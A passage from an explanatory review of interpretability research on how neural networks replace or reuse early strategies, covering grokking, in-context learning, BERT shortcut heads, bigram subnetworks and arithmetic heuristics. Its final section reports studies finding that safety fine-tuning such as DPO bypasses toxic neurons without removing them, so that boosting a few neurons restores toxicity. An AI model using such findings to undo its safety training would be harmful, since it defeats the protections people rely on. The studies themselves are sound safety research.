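The delay formula has good support for modular arithmetic. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports 293 training runs on modular arithmetic and sparse parity, a task in which the answer depends on whether the sum of a few hidden input digits is odd or even. The delay was nearly inversely proportional to both weight decay and learning rate, and it rose with the logarithm of the norm ratio (correlation of 0.91).

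The evidence for actual shortcuts is much weaker. Truong and Truong trained image classifiers on pictures with colored borders, where the color matched the right answer 95% of the time, and tested them on pictures without borders. Their main model's test accuracy was 58 to 69% under weak weight decay, 55 to 58% under intermediate decay and 26 to 44% under strong decay. The networks trained with weak decay should have kept the shortcut, but they did best. The delay also did not shrink in proportion to the decay. A larger network did best under intermediate decay, with 78% compared with 74% under weak decay, but that comparison used only one run per setting.

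How often the border matched the answer in training affected accuracy far more than weight decay did. When it matched in 50% of the training pictures, accuracy without borders was 78%. At 95%, accuracy was 58.5%, and at 100% it was 10%, the same as guessing. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually indicates the kind of bird, accuracy on the hardest group was below 10% at every strength of weight decay. Truong and Truong say this is because the shortcut and the real features do not differ clearly in norm there. If so, the theory explains little about such cases.

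A more basic problem is that shortcuts may not need large weights. Truong and Truong assume that they do, but also say that networks find the shortcut first because it has the smaller norm. Memorizing requires more weight with every new example. A rule such as "answer yes if the words match" needs about the same weight for a thousand examples as for a million, and may well need less than parsing a sentence does. Weight decay would then favor the shortcut. The better method would displace it only if the shortcut's errors on conflict cases in the training data added more to the loss than the better method's extra weight adds to the weight penalty.

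The norm may also determine only when a network changes its strategy. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held the norm fixed by rescaling the weights after every training step. Networks grokked at whatever norm they were held to, but holding the norm 10% higher roughly doubled the time they took to grok. The effect changed when the researchers added layer normalization, which rescales the signals between layers so that larger weights no longer mean larger outputs. Most language models have some form of normalization. Other researchers have seen networks grok while the norm was rising, so a shrinking norm can't be the only cause.

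### A strategy that fades but leaves a layer behind

A later strategy can also displace an early one because it fits the training data better. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a case in which the early strategy, in-context learning, was the more flexible one. In-context learning is the ability to use information in the current input, such as a few worked examples, without changing the weights. In some networks it appears during training and later fades.

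Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each input showed two characters with their labels and then a third character, the query, which the network had to label. One of the first two always belonged to the same class as the query, so the network could find the matching character and copy its label. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its weights. Both methods give the same answer on training inputs, so the researchers used four tests to tell them apart.

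| Test | What the network sees | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | A matching character, but with the labels replaced by 0 and 1 | Only reading labels from the input gives the right answer |
| In-weights | No matching character, and the right label is absent | Only a stored label gives the right answer |
| Mixed | No matching character, but the right label appears beside another one | A stored label works, including one the network can use only when it appears in the input |
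| Flip | A matching character, but with the two labels swapped | 100% means the network reads labels from the input, and 0% means it uses stored ones |

The Flip test is the most useful because it puts the two strategies in conflict. If a network learned that character X has label 24 and Y has label 25, the test pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, and the network must then label one of them. Both labels are available, so the network's answer shows which strategy prevails when the two disagree. The in-context and mixed tests show whether each strategy is present.

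The network first learned to read labels from the input, and its Flip score rose. From about 3 million to 20 million training inputs, both strategies were present, while the Flip score fell below 50% and towards zero. By the end, the network used stored labels. It could do this only when the right label appeared somewhere in the input, since its accuracy on the in-weights test was 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for guessing among all the labels. Singh and colleagues call the final strategy "context-constrained in-weights learning". For most of the change, a test of either strategy alone would have detected that strategy, even after the other had become dominant.

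The network uses both layers to read a label from the input. Attention heads in layer 1 attach information about each character to the label that follows it. Heads in layer 2 then find the label whose attached character matches the query and copy that label to the output. In the later strategy, heads in layer 2 still find a label and copy it, but heads in layer 1 attend mainly to the label itself instead of the character before it. Layer 2 therefore selects the label that was paired with the query during training, regardless of which character precedes it in the input.

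Singh and colleagues confirmed this by swapping weights between checkpoints. When they put layer 2 from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved almost exactly as before, except at the very start of training. Checkpoints that read labels from the input continued to do so, even though their new layer 2 came from a network that used stored labels. When the researchers instead kept layer 1 fixed at one checkpoint and combined it with layer 2 from later ones, the network's behavior stopped changing. The change in strategy therefore happened almost entirely in layer 1.

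Training overwrote the first half of the early strategy, but the later strategy reused the second half. This partial survival also affects how easily the early strategy can return. Singh and colleagues trained a new network on data it could solve only by reading from the input, and it made almost no progress for a long time. When they gave it layer 2 from the end of the original run, it learned quickly.

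These apparent savings may not be a trace of the early strategy. The researchers trained another network on data that could be solved only with stored labels, so it never needed to read labels from the input. Its layer 2 also helped a new network learn to read them when taken from between about 10 million and 32 million training inputs. The later strategy can therefore build the useful parts by itself. After 32 million inputs, this layer no longer helped, whereas layer 2 from the end of the original run did. The early strategy may have left something useful in the original layer, or the original training data may have kept that layer more flexible.

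A better control would be a network that trained on the original data but never used the early strategy. Singh and colleagues made one by preventing layer 1 from attending to the previous item. It learned to use stored labels at about the usual speed, so a network doesn't need to learn the early strategy before the later one. If this network's layer 2 sped up learning of the early strategy as much as the original network's layer 2 did, the head start would not come from having used that strategy before.

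The researchers summarize the competition and sharing in a small mathematical model. With slightly simplified notation, its loss is

L = (E₁ + μ) · E₂ + α · |a|² · |d|²,

where E₁ and E₂ are the errors of the early and later strategies. The early strategy uses a part *a*, the later one uses a part *d*, and both use the same remaining parts. The last term penalizes having *a* and *d* at once, since layer 1 cannot easily do both jobs. The part *d* is larger and so takes longer to learn. If μ is above zero, even a perfect early strategy leaves some loss, and the lowest loss is reached only when *d* is complete and *a* has shrunk to zero. If μ is zero, the early strategy is as good as the later one, and it stays because it got there first.

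In the original data, the matching character was a different drawing from the query, which made matching harder. When Singh and colleagues used the identical drawing, the network kept its early strategy of reading labels from the input, and its Flip score approached 100%. The strategy also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer with the same change. The early strategy had been displaced because it did slightly worse on the training data, and longer training did not displace it once that disadvantage was gone.

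A strategy that has faded may come back later in the same training run. When the researchers added feed-forward layers and used fewer drawings of each character, the networks' ability to read labels from the input appeared, faded and returned. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions about those networks' final strategy.

### Races between circuits

The strategy a network learns can depend on how quickly it learns each one, as well as on which works better in the end. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a similar task with 100 labeled items in each input. The network could memorize the label of every item in the dataset or copy the label from a matching item in the input. In their simplified model, a feed-forward part memorizes, an attention head copies, and the network adds their scores.

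At first, the copying head learns at a speed proportional to *c*/N, where *N* is the number of items in the input and *c* is the average probability that the memorizing part gives to the wrong answer. As memory improves, *c* falls from ½ towards zero and copying develops more slowly. If the network memorizes everything first, it never learns to copy. The two parts can interfere without sharing any weights, because each reduces the error that the other would have learned from, as the shortcut did in the toy model.

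A network with more items to memorize takes longer to memorize them and is more likely to learn to copy instead. In the full network, the threshold for copying was about 10,000 items. Near that threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either learned to copy quite early or never did. The theory also predicted that the threshold would rise with the length of the input to the power 1.43, and the measured power was 1.41.

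If copying wins the race, memory continues to improve, but very slowly. Whether it eventually displaces copying depends on regularization. Let *w* be the strength of the copying head's output, *u* a measure of how much the network has left to memorize (starting at about 1 and falling towards zero), and λ the strength of the decay on *w*. The loss is then roughly u·e^(−w) + λw²/2, which is lowest when

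w · e^w = u/λ.

With decay λ = 0.001, *w* starts at about 5.2, then falls to 0.57 when *u* reaches 0.001 and to 0.01 when *u* reaches 0.00001. So the copying head weakens as memory replaces it. Without decay, *w* never falls and the network keeps both strategies.

In this analysis, decay acts only on *w*, the strength of the head's output. The part that finds the matching item is not subject to decay, so it could survive after *w* has fallen almost to zero, and the network could then relearn copying quickly. A strategy can disappear from a network's answers while most of the mechanism behind it remains.

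Weight decay does not always help the later strategy. Varma and colleagues cite another study in which the ability to read labels from the input faded without weight decay but stayed strong with it. This is compatible with Nguyen and Reddy's result, because the effect depends on which circuit weight decay penalizes more. Nguyen and Reddy applied much stronger decay to the attention head than to the memorizing part.

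Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, tested the idea of a race more directly. They trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences of ten possible states generated by Markov chains, which are tables giving the chance of each next state given only the current one. They varied the number of chains used in training. The network could estimate the chances from the sequence itself, which also works for new chains, or identify which training chain produced the sequence and use its memorized table.

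All networks began by predicting states from how often each had occurred so far. Those trained on fewer than about 94 chains then started to memorize the chains, while those trained on more abruptly learned the general method of checking which states had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general method without changing what the network could compute, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorizing by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose about tenfold. Both results fit a race between memorizing and learning the general method, and the first is hard to explain by a limit on what the network can store.

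Between 94 and about 7,000 chains, the network learned the general method first but later switched to memorizing, because recalling the exact table gives a lower training loss than estimating it from one sequence. Above about 7,000, it apparently kept the general method indefinitely, perhaps because it could not store so many tables. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation. The time before the switch grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − *K*)², where *K* is the number of chains, so going from 3,500 to 6,300 chains would make it 25 times as long. Toward the upper end of this range, the general method can therefore look permanent in any experiment of practical length, even though the network will eventually abandon it.

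Part of the general circuit also survived the switch to memorizing in this network. The first layer attends to the previous state in both methods, and it kept doing so while the second layer stopped matching and instead averaged over the whole sequence. In the network that Singh and colleagues studied, the first layer changed and the second stayed. Which layer survives evidently depends on what the new strategy can use.

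### Conditions for displacement, and how far large models meet them

In all these networks, training continued to disfavor the early strategy. In modular addition, weight decay penalized the memorizing weights, and in the character task, the early strategy did slightly worse on the training data. When Singh and colleagues removed that disadvantage, the early strategy persisted. Both kinds of pressure are present when large language models are pretrained, but many of their early strategies remain useful. For example, Michaelov and colleagues found that models still rely on word frequency late in training. Weight decay is also much weaker in pretraining than in Nanda's network, and normalization may make a strategy's strength depend less on the size of its weights.

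Displacement also takes a long time. Nanda's network went through the same 3,830 examples about 14,000 times before cleanup ended, whereas a language model usually sees most of its training text only once or a few times. By the earlier calculation, weight decay could nearly remove a useless strategy during a long pretraining run, but not during short fine-tuning.

The third condition is that the two strategies use separate circuits, so that one can weaken without damaging the other. Networks trained on modular addition come close to meeting it. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation requires one group of fast, inefficient circuits and one group of slow, efficient ones, with nothing in between. A language model has many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, which probably differ widely in speed and efficiency and contribute to the same predictions. Even the two-layer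 transformers kept a layer that both strategies could use. The overlap seems to go further in BERT, where the attention heads behind the early word-matching shortcuts are also necessary for later general competence.

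## Networks that build general competence on early shortcuts

BERT's late improvement on conflict cases outwardly resembles grokking, but Bhaskar and colleagues found evidence against the kind of competition between methods seen in modular addition. There, a compact general circuit replaces a larger one that memorizes answers. If BERT's two methods competed in the same way, each would have its own parts, and the network would need fewer parts once the better method took over. Neither prediction held in their tests.

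### Nine heads in every subnetwork

To find subnetworks, the researchers froze a fine-tuned BERT and searched for attention heads and feed-forward layers they could switch off while changing its answers as little as possible. They ran the search from twelve random starting points, first removing half the parts and then 70%.

With half of the parts removed, all twelve subnetworks scored within about 3 points of the full model on ordinary MNLI items, but their scores on conflict cases varied widely. One got 41% of the swapped pairs right and 18% of pairs like "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Another got 20% of the first kind right and 50% of the second. With 70% removed, nearly every subnetwork followed the shortcuts on almost every kind of conflict case, but they scored 74 to 76% on ordinary items, seven to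 nine points below the full model's 83%.

Nine of BERT's 144 heads appeared in all of these subnetworks. Some overlap is expected, because the searches were not random and any head that matters for the task should turn up repeatedly. If each of the twelve searches had kept a random 30% of the heads, the expected number to survive all twelve would be 144 × 0.3¹², or about 0.00008. It is more informative that the same nine heads were already in the subnetworks of the checkpoint saved just before BERT began to generalize. Four of the nine link a word in one sentence to the same word in the other. Most of the rest attend to neighboring words or to the marker that separates the sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the *heuristic core*.

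BERT also needed more parts as it generalized. Bhaskar and colleagues define a model's effective size on a test as the size of the smallest subnetwork that scores within 3 points of the full model. During fine-tuning, effective size hardly changed on ordinary items but rose steeply on conflict cases as accuracy rose, whereas in grokking it falls. They conclude that BERT first learns a few heads that compute simple features, such as which words match, and then adds heads that use their results.

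### What BERT loses without the early heads

If BERT's better method depends on the word-matching heads, switching off those heads should damage the method. The table shows BERT's accuracy with different heads switched off.

| Heads switched off | Ordinary items | Swapped pairs | "If" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 33.5% |
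| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4% | 70.3% | 28.5% |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5% | 68.6% | 28.2% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% |
| The three heads above together | 80.4% | 3.6% | 20.1% |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 41.1% |

Removing three early heads lowers BERT's score by 83 points on the swapped pairs but by only 3 on ordinary items. If those heads were part of a competing shortcut, removing them should have improved its score on conflict cases, as removing the outcompeted shortcut does in the toy model. A developer therefore can't make this BERT more robust by removing the heads it used for its shortcut.

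The 3.6% figure is well below what the toy model would suggest. In that model, a network that reuses its shortcut drops to guessing when it loses the shortcut's parts, which would give about 50% here. BERT instead answered "yes" to almost every swapped pair, so something outside the three heads must still bias it toward "yes" when the sentences are similar. The feed-forward layers may contribute to this bias, since the searches never removed any of them. The better method needs the three heads to overcome the bias, because a network has to find the doctor and the president in both sentences before it can notice that they have changed places.

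Without head 10 in layer 10, one of the core's later heads, BERT gets more of the "if" pairs right but slightly fewer of the swapped ones. So BERT seems to reuse the early part of its shortcut, while some later parts still push it toward the wrong answer on certain sentences.

A useful control would be a BERT model fine-tuned on data in which matching words predict nothing. If it relied on the same heads, then the better method needs word matching regardless of what the network learned first. Results from a second task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, give a hint of this. Eight heads appeared in every subnetwork for that task, and five of them also belong to the core for sentence pairs. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these heads may already match words before any fine-tuning. In that case, the shortcut's parts existed before fine-tuning, which first used them crudely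 and then used them well.

The main results also held for RoBERTa and GPT-2, with some differences in GPT-2. These models are all small by current standards, and the researchers warn that models with 7 billion or more weights may generalize differently.

### Word-pair predictions in larger models

Larger models also start with crude word statistics, such as bigram predictions, which use only the current token to predict the next one. After "United", for example, a bigram prediction gives "States" a high probability whatever the rest of the passage is about. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched for this early behavior inside models with up to 1 billion weights.

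They kept each model's weights fixed and trained a mask that decides which weights to keep and which to set to zero. The mask minimizes

loss = (mismatch with bigram predictions) + λ · (share of weights kept),

so a larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. To judge the result, they compared surprisals. The surprisal of a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that a model gave it. A correlation of *r* = 1 would mean that the subnetwork's surprisals rise and fall exactly in line with those of a bigram model.

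In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with about 1.4 million weights, 0.17% of those searched, reached a correlation of *r* = 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the full model. The best subnetworks needed about 10 million weights in both small and large models, so they make up a smaller share of larger models.

The bigram subnetworks also persist after the full model's predictions become less bigram-like. Across 16 checkpoints of Pythia 1B, the match between subnetwork and bigram predictions peaked at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were most bigram-like. The match then declined slowly; for subnetworks of 500,000 weights, the estimated correlation fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at the end of training, step 143,000. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training adapts some of these weights to subtler predictions, which makes the bigram information harder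 to extract.

A search this flexible may partly build the subnetwork it finds. Chang and Bergen also ran it on a randomly initialized Pythia 1B, with no pressure to keep the subnetwork small, and found one with *r* = 0.896, compared with 0.987 in the trained model. When they gave the random network the trained model's token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the input and output, *r* rose to 0.986. Without a limit on subnetwork size, the embeddings therefore explain nearly all of the trained model's advantage. The embeddings alone gave only 0.628, but the search could make up the difference using random weights.

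The small subnetworks are better evidence. With the same number of weights, the untrained model gave lower correlations than the trained one. Removing the bigram subnetwork from a trained model also ruined its predictions, and the model then wrote text that repeated a single common token. Removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. When the researchers searched for the few weights that best preserve the full model's predictions, the result included 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times as much as expected by chance.

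The model needs these weights, but possibly for something other than bigram predictions. Most of them are in feed-forward layers, with the largest group in the first. The first layer turns a representation of the current token into something closer to a representation of the next. All later layers work from that result, so damage to the first layer could wreck the model even if no trace of the early strategy were left. Chang and Bergen likewise do not claim that a trained model makes hidden bigram predictions as a step toward its answer.

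### Arithmetic from many small rules

In BERT, later heads use what earlier heads compute. Language models seem to learn arithmetic differently, by gradually collecting rules that each contribute a little to the answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". They found neither a general procedure, like carrying digits, nor a stored table of answers.

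Individual neurons in the middle and late feed-forward layers respond to simple patterns in the numbers. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the answers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, or when it falls in a certain range. No single rule determines the answer, but when the result is 158, many of them each raise its score slightly, and together they make it the highest. About 200 neurons per layer, 1.5% of the total, are enough for nearly all of the model's performance, and the researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a recognizable rule.

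Researchers tested the rules by removing all the neurons for one rule at a time. This lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The remaining rules still produced many correct answers.

Nikankin and colleagues examined the version of Pythia with 6.9 billion weights every 10,000 steps between training steps 23,000 and 143,000. The final rules accumulated gradually over this period. At each checkpoint, the rule neurons that would last to the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of what all the rule neurons contributed. The rest came from neurons that later lost their role.

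The researchers also tested whether the model used a different method earlier in training. At every checkpoint, they took problems the model solved correctly and switched off the neurons whose rules applied to those problems. Switching off 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, while switching off randomly chosen rule neurons lowered it much less. A model with another way of doing arithmetic should have kept some accuracy.

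This is good evidence that the rules did not replace some other working method after step 23,000. But that step, the first checkpoint with good arithmetic, is 16% of the way through training, and the study does not cover what the model did before then, when it was still bad at arithmetic. Early rules survive here because they remain useful. Each one is too crude to solve a problem alone, and the model's imperfect competence comes from having many of them.

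### Memorizing built on a general method

A network can also learn a general method first and then build memorized exceptions on top of it. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers. The network could fit those examples only by memorizing them.

The network learned to add before it memorized the wrong answers. By step 4,000, it answered nearly all of the mislabeled problems correctly, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. After step 5,000, it began to give those wrong answers. By the end of training, it reproduced almost all of the answers in its training data, right and wrong, and solved almost all new problems correctly.

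The network still did the addition on problems where it had memorized a wrong answer. When Du and colleagues read out the first digit of the answer just before the last layer, it was correct about 50% of the time and matched the memorized answer about 10% of the time. After the last layer, those figures were close to 0% and 100%. For 3536 + 4028, the network should answer 7564 but had learned to answer 6108. One neuron that helps with additions of this size had an activity of 2.07 on this problem before memorization and 0.18 afterwards, but it behaved much as before on other problems. When the researchers restored the neurons' earlier activity, the memorized answers largely disappeared and the network still added correctly.

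A second experiment tested whether memorized answers depend on the reasoning or only occur alongside it. The network had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", which require working out who the mentor is. Removing the mentor's identity from the network's internal activity made memorized wrong answers less likely, even though the network could link those answers directly to the questions. The removal did more damage to the reasoned answers.

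In the terms used here, the network suppresses its early strategy on a few inputs, partly by reusing that strategy. The result shows that a network can give a new answer every time while still computing the old one. But the early strategy has an obvious reason to survive, because 95% of the training problems still need it. It is also the better of the two, and the networks are tiny, so the result does not show that a useless shortcut would last as long.

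### Components and dispositions

The nine heads in BERT are a component, and answering "yes" whenever the words match is a disposition. The full model has largely lost that disposition on swapped pairs, which it gets right 87% of the time, but it has kept a similar one on "if" pairs, which it gets right only 33% of the time. The same heads are present in both cases, so finding them doesn't tell a researcher how the model will answer.

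A surviving component may still make it easier for a disposition to return. Bhaskar and colleagues made a fairly competent BERT follow shortcuts again by removing parts of it, without changing the remaining weights. But normal use doesn't switch off 70% of a network's parts, so this does not show that the full model is disposed to follow the shortcuts.

A disposition may also persist after the parts of the network that first produced it are gone, if later training keeps rewarding the same behavior when other parts produce it. Researchers therefore have to test the finished model for dispositions separately, using conflict cases.

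### The pull of probable text

One early strategy of language models is to predict whatever text is common. McCoy, who led the HANS study, later tested whether finished models still lean that way on tasks where it should not matter. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, chose tasks with a single correct answer that follows from a rule. (Autoregression here means predicting each word from the words before it.)

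GPT-4 decoded messages in which every letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet with 51% accuracy when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words, although the rule was the same. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not. In one example, it correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29, a number that is much less common in text.

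How common the task is also matters. The cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet appears over 100 times as often on the internet as the one that shifts each letter 12 places. GPT-4 was asked to decode a 12-place message saying that something was not exactly planned from the start, and it wrongly produced a fluent sentence about not being ready for the apocalypse.

An outcompeted strategy would produce these errors. Suppose applying the rule makes the right answer 100 times as likely as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 20 times as common in text. If the model multiplies these two ratios, the right answer is 5 times as likely as the wrong one, and the model gives it 83% of the time. If the right answer is instead 20 times as common, it is 2,000 times as likely. The model follows the rule equally well in both cases, and only how common the answers are in text differs.

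Training models to reason at length has reduced this pull without removing it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model of this kind. It did better than earlier models on many tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. At first, o1 also seemed to do rare versions of a task as well as common ones. But when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that start with the same letter, it was clearly better at alphabetical order than at the reverse.

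The model o1 formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of a list of words, but it used far more reasoning tokens for second letters, the rarer task. This resembles the extra time that adults need for counterintuitive statements, and it is just as hard to interpret. The model may have been overcoming a tendency to use first letters, or using second letters may take more work. *CipherBank* (2025) likewise reports that models decode structured text better than less structured text, and attributes this to models filling in plausible language when they should apply the rule.

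Much newer models still have trouble counting. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many there were. Each model was almost always exactly right up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Turning on reasoning left the median unchanged across 77 models, though it typically used over 200 times as many tokens.

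Beyond the limit, answers that were far off tended to be round numbers, whatever the true count. A model probably falls back on round numbers when its main method has failed, much as a person who has lost count may guess one. The pattern resembles GPT-4's preference for 30 over 29, but the models don't seem to be replacing a good count with a familiar number, because by then they no longer have an exact count. In six open models, Dai and Fan could still detect the rough size of the count in the early layers, but the signal in the last layer fell as the true count rose.

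### Familiar puzzles with a detail changed

Changing one detail of a well-known puzzle creates a stricter conflict case, because the familiar answer is now wrong and the new one is often easier. *Phantom Recall* (2025) reports that models more often than not apply the original puzzle's reasoning to the changed version.

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without extended reasoning on 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered mathematics problems. One puzzle is based on Fibonacci's rabbits, a classic problem about a pair that keeps breeding, but it states that the pair is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. One reasoning model interpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and calculated the usual sequence.

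To distinguish this from careless reading, the researchers had another model check whether each response showed an understanding of the puzzle's conditions. The table shows the share of responses that did, and the share of those that also had the right answer.

| Model | Took in the conditions, without → with reasoning | Then answered correctly, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84% → 96% | 74% → 38% |
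| Qwen3-235B | 86% → 97% | 74% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 80% → 97% | 66% → 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 94% | 70% → 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% → 80% | 80% → 66% |

Three of these models understood the puzzles more often with reasoning but solved fewer of them. Gemini hardly changed, so reasoning does not always make the habit worse. Some of the errors may come from a reasonable guess about the user. Someone who asks about infertile rabbits in the words of a famous problem may have made a mistake, and the models often reasoned that the question contained one. Adding a note that addressed such habits raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered competition problems from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the note, but most of the errors remained.

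The most recent of these tests, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), compared models with people on 30 riddles from the internet and on altered versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 85% of the original riddles and 51% of the altered ones, while 100 adults solved 51% and 81%. In 91% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick.

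The models ran without extended reasoning, so these scores don't show their best performance. The models also differed a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped looking for a trick on most altered riddles, while each of the others kept looking for one on more than a third.

Fascendini and colleagues then measured how well each model had memorized each riddle by giving it the first 40% of the text and asking for the rest. Better memorization raised the odds of solving the original riddle by 43% and lowered the odds of solving the altered version by 24%. If models were reacting only to a riddle's style, memorizing one riddle should not make its altered version harder to solve. This is the best evidence in these studies that a memorized answer interferes with giving the correct one.

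### Whether the pull is a leftover

None of these tests shows that a strategy survived from early training. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting probable text through the last step, so a model that relies on probability is using a strategy that was useful throughout training. The model is more like a child who still counts on her fingers than an adult who knows that air is matter but is slow to judge it so.

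Relying on probability can also be correct. If a model is unsure of one letter in a decoded message, it should prefer the letter that makes a word. Fascendini and colleagues consider the same defense for models that treat a question as a riddle because it looks like one, since nearly all such questions are riddles. They answer that the models still fail to check whether the particular question needs a trick. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the habit is left over from early training.

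Some of the habit may develop after pretraining, when models are trained to reason. Jang and colleagues found more of it in most models with this training, but they did not establish which part of the training is responsible.

To connect the behavior with an early component, researchers would have to weaken that component and see whether the bias toward probable text weakens too. The bigram subnetwork is an obvious candidate, but removing it leaves a model that repeats a single common token rather than one that can decode a cipher without bias.

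## What safety fine-tuning changes inside a model

Safety fine-tuning starts from a finished pretrained model, so researchers can see how much of the model's existing mechanisms it changed. They compare the model's weights before and after fine-tuning, as well as its activations, which are the numbers its parts output for a given input.

### A thin change over an old ability

Nobody knows exactly what a large model learned in pretraining, so Jain, Kirk and colleagues used small transformers whose training they controlled. In the main experiment of *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), they first trained a model to count letters in a string, with far more examples for the letter *a* than for *b*, then fine-tuned it to count only *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model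 could either learn to count *b* or take the shortcut of counting *a* and adding one.

Models with little earlier practice on *b* took the shortcut, and their answers suggested that they could no longer count *a*. Yet when Jain and colleagues removed 5 to 15 neurons, the models got better at counting *a* again and worse at the new task. The researchers could also still use probes to recover the number of *a*'s from the models' internal activity. They call the small added part a *wrapper*. The models no longer reported the number of *a*'s, but still used it to produce the new answer.

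The design favored this outcome, because adding one to an existing count is about the smallest change a network could make. The size of the change also depended on the training. When the fine-tuning learning rate was a tenth of the pretraining rate instead of a hundredth, the probes sometimes found less. The researchers also wrote a counting program directly into the weights of some models to see which letters the models attended to. After fine-tuning, these models still attended to *a*, except when the learning rate was high and the data offered no shortcut.

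A second experiment came closer to safety fine-tuning. Researchers trained small language models to write children's stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. At the lower learning rate, probes could still detect twists about as well as before fine-tuning. Probes did worse on a model that had never seen a twist in pretraining, a control that most other studies lack.

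But a probe that detects twists measures recognition, and a model may need to recognize twists to avoid them. Some of the fine-tuning also barely worked. Only one of the three methods reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the control model's level. With the other two, between 31% and 69% of stories still had one, so those models' ability to write twists was hardly hidden.

### Toxic neurons that stay in place

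Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a real undesired behavior, the tendency of GPT-2 to continue some texts with insults and obscenities. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. For each text, let *r* = ln(p_new/p_old), where p_old is the probability the original model gave the text and p_new the probability the model gives it now. The loss for a pair is

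−ln σ(β(r_preferred − r_rejected)),

where σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from rejected to preferred texts, relative to where it started.

The researchers looked for the source of the toxic words in the feed-forward layers. Each of these layers takes in a signal *x*, a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The layer adds

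Σ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ,

a sum over its neurons. The vector kᵢ determines which signals activate neuron *i*, and vᵢ is what the neuron contributes when active. In some neurons, vᵢ makes obscenities more probable.

DPO reduced the average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic neurons' vectors hardly changed. The neurons were less active because earlier layers now shifted *x* away from the region that activates them. This shift was the sum of many small changes across the model. For example, if 50,000 neurons each move *x* by 0.00002 in the same direction, the total movement is 1, which can be enough to keep a later neuron inactive. To check that the toxic neurons still worked, Lee and colleagues made seven of them easier to activate, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text, not removed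 it.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), a later study by Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues, found that lower activity in toxic neurons explains only a small part of the improvement. The researchers took four models before DPO and set selected neurons to the activity they would have after it. Changing the 256 most toxic neurons this way produced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

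The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the signal away from toxicity, and the others moved it toward toxicity. Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful ones into four groups by whether a neuron's vector points toward or away from toxic words and whether its activity was positive or negative before DPO. Changing all four groups together reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and slightly less in the other two. The test left out the neurons that moved the signal toward toxicity, so this result is weaker confirmation than it sounds.

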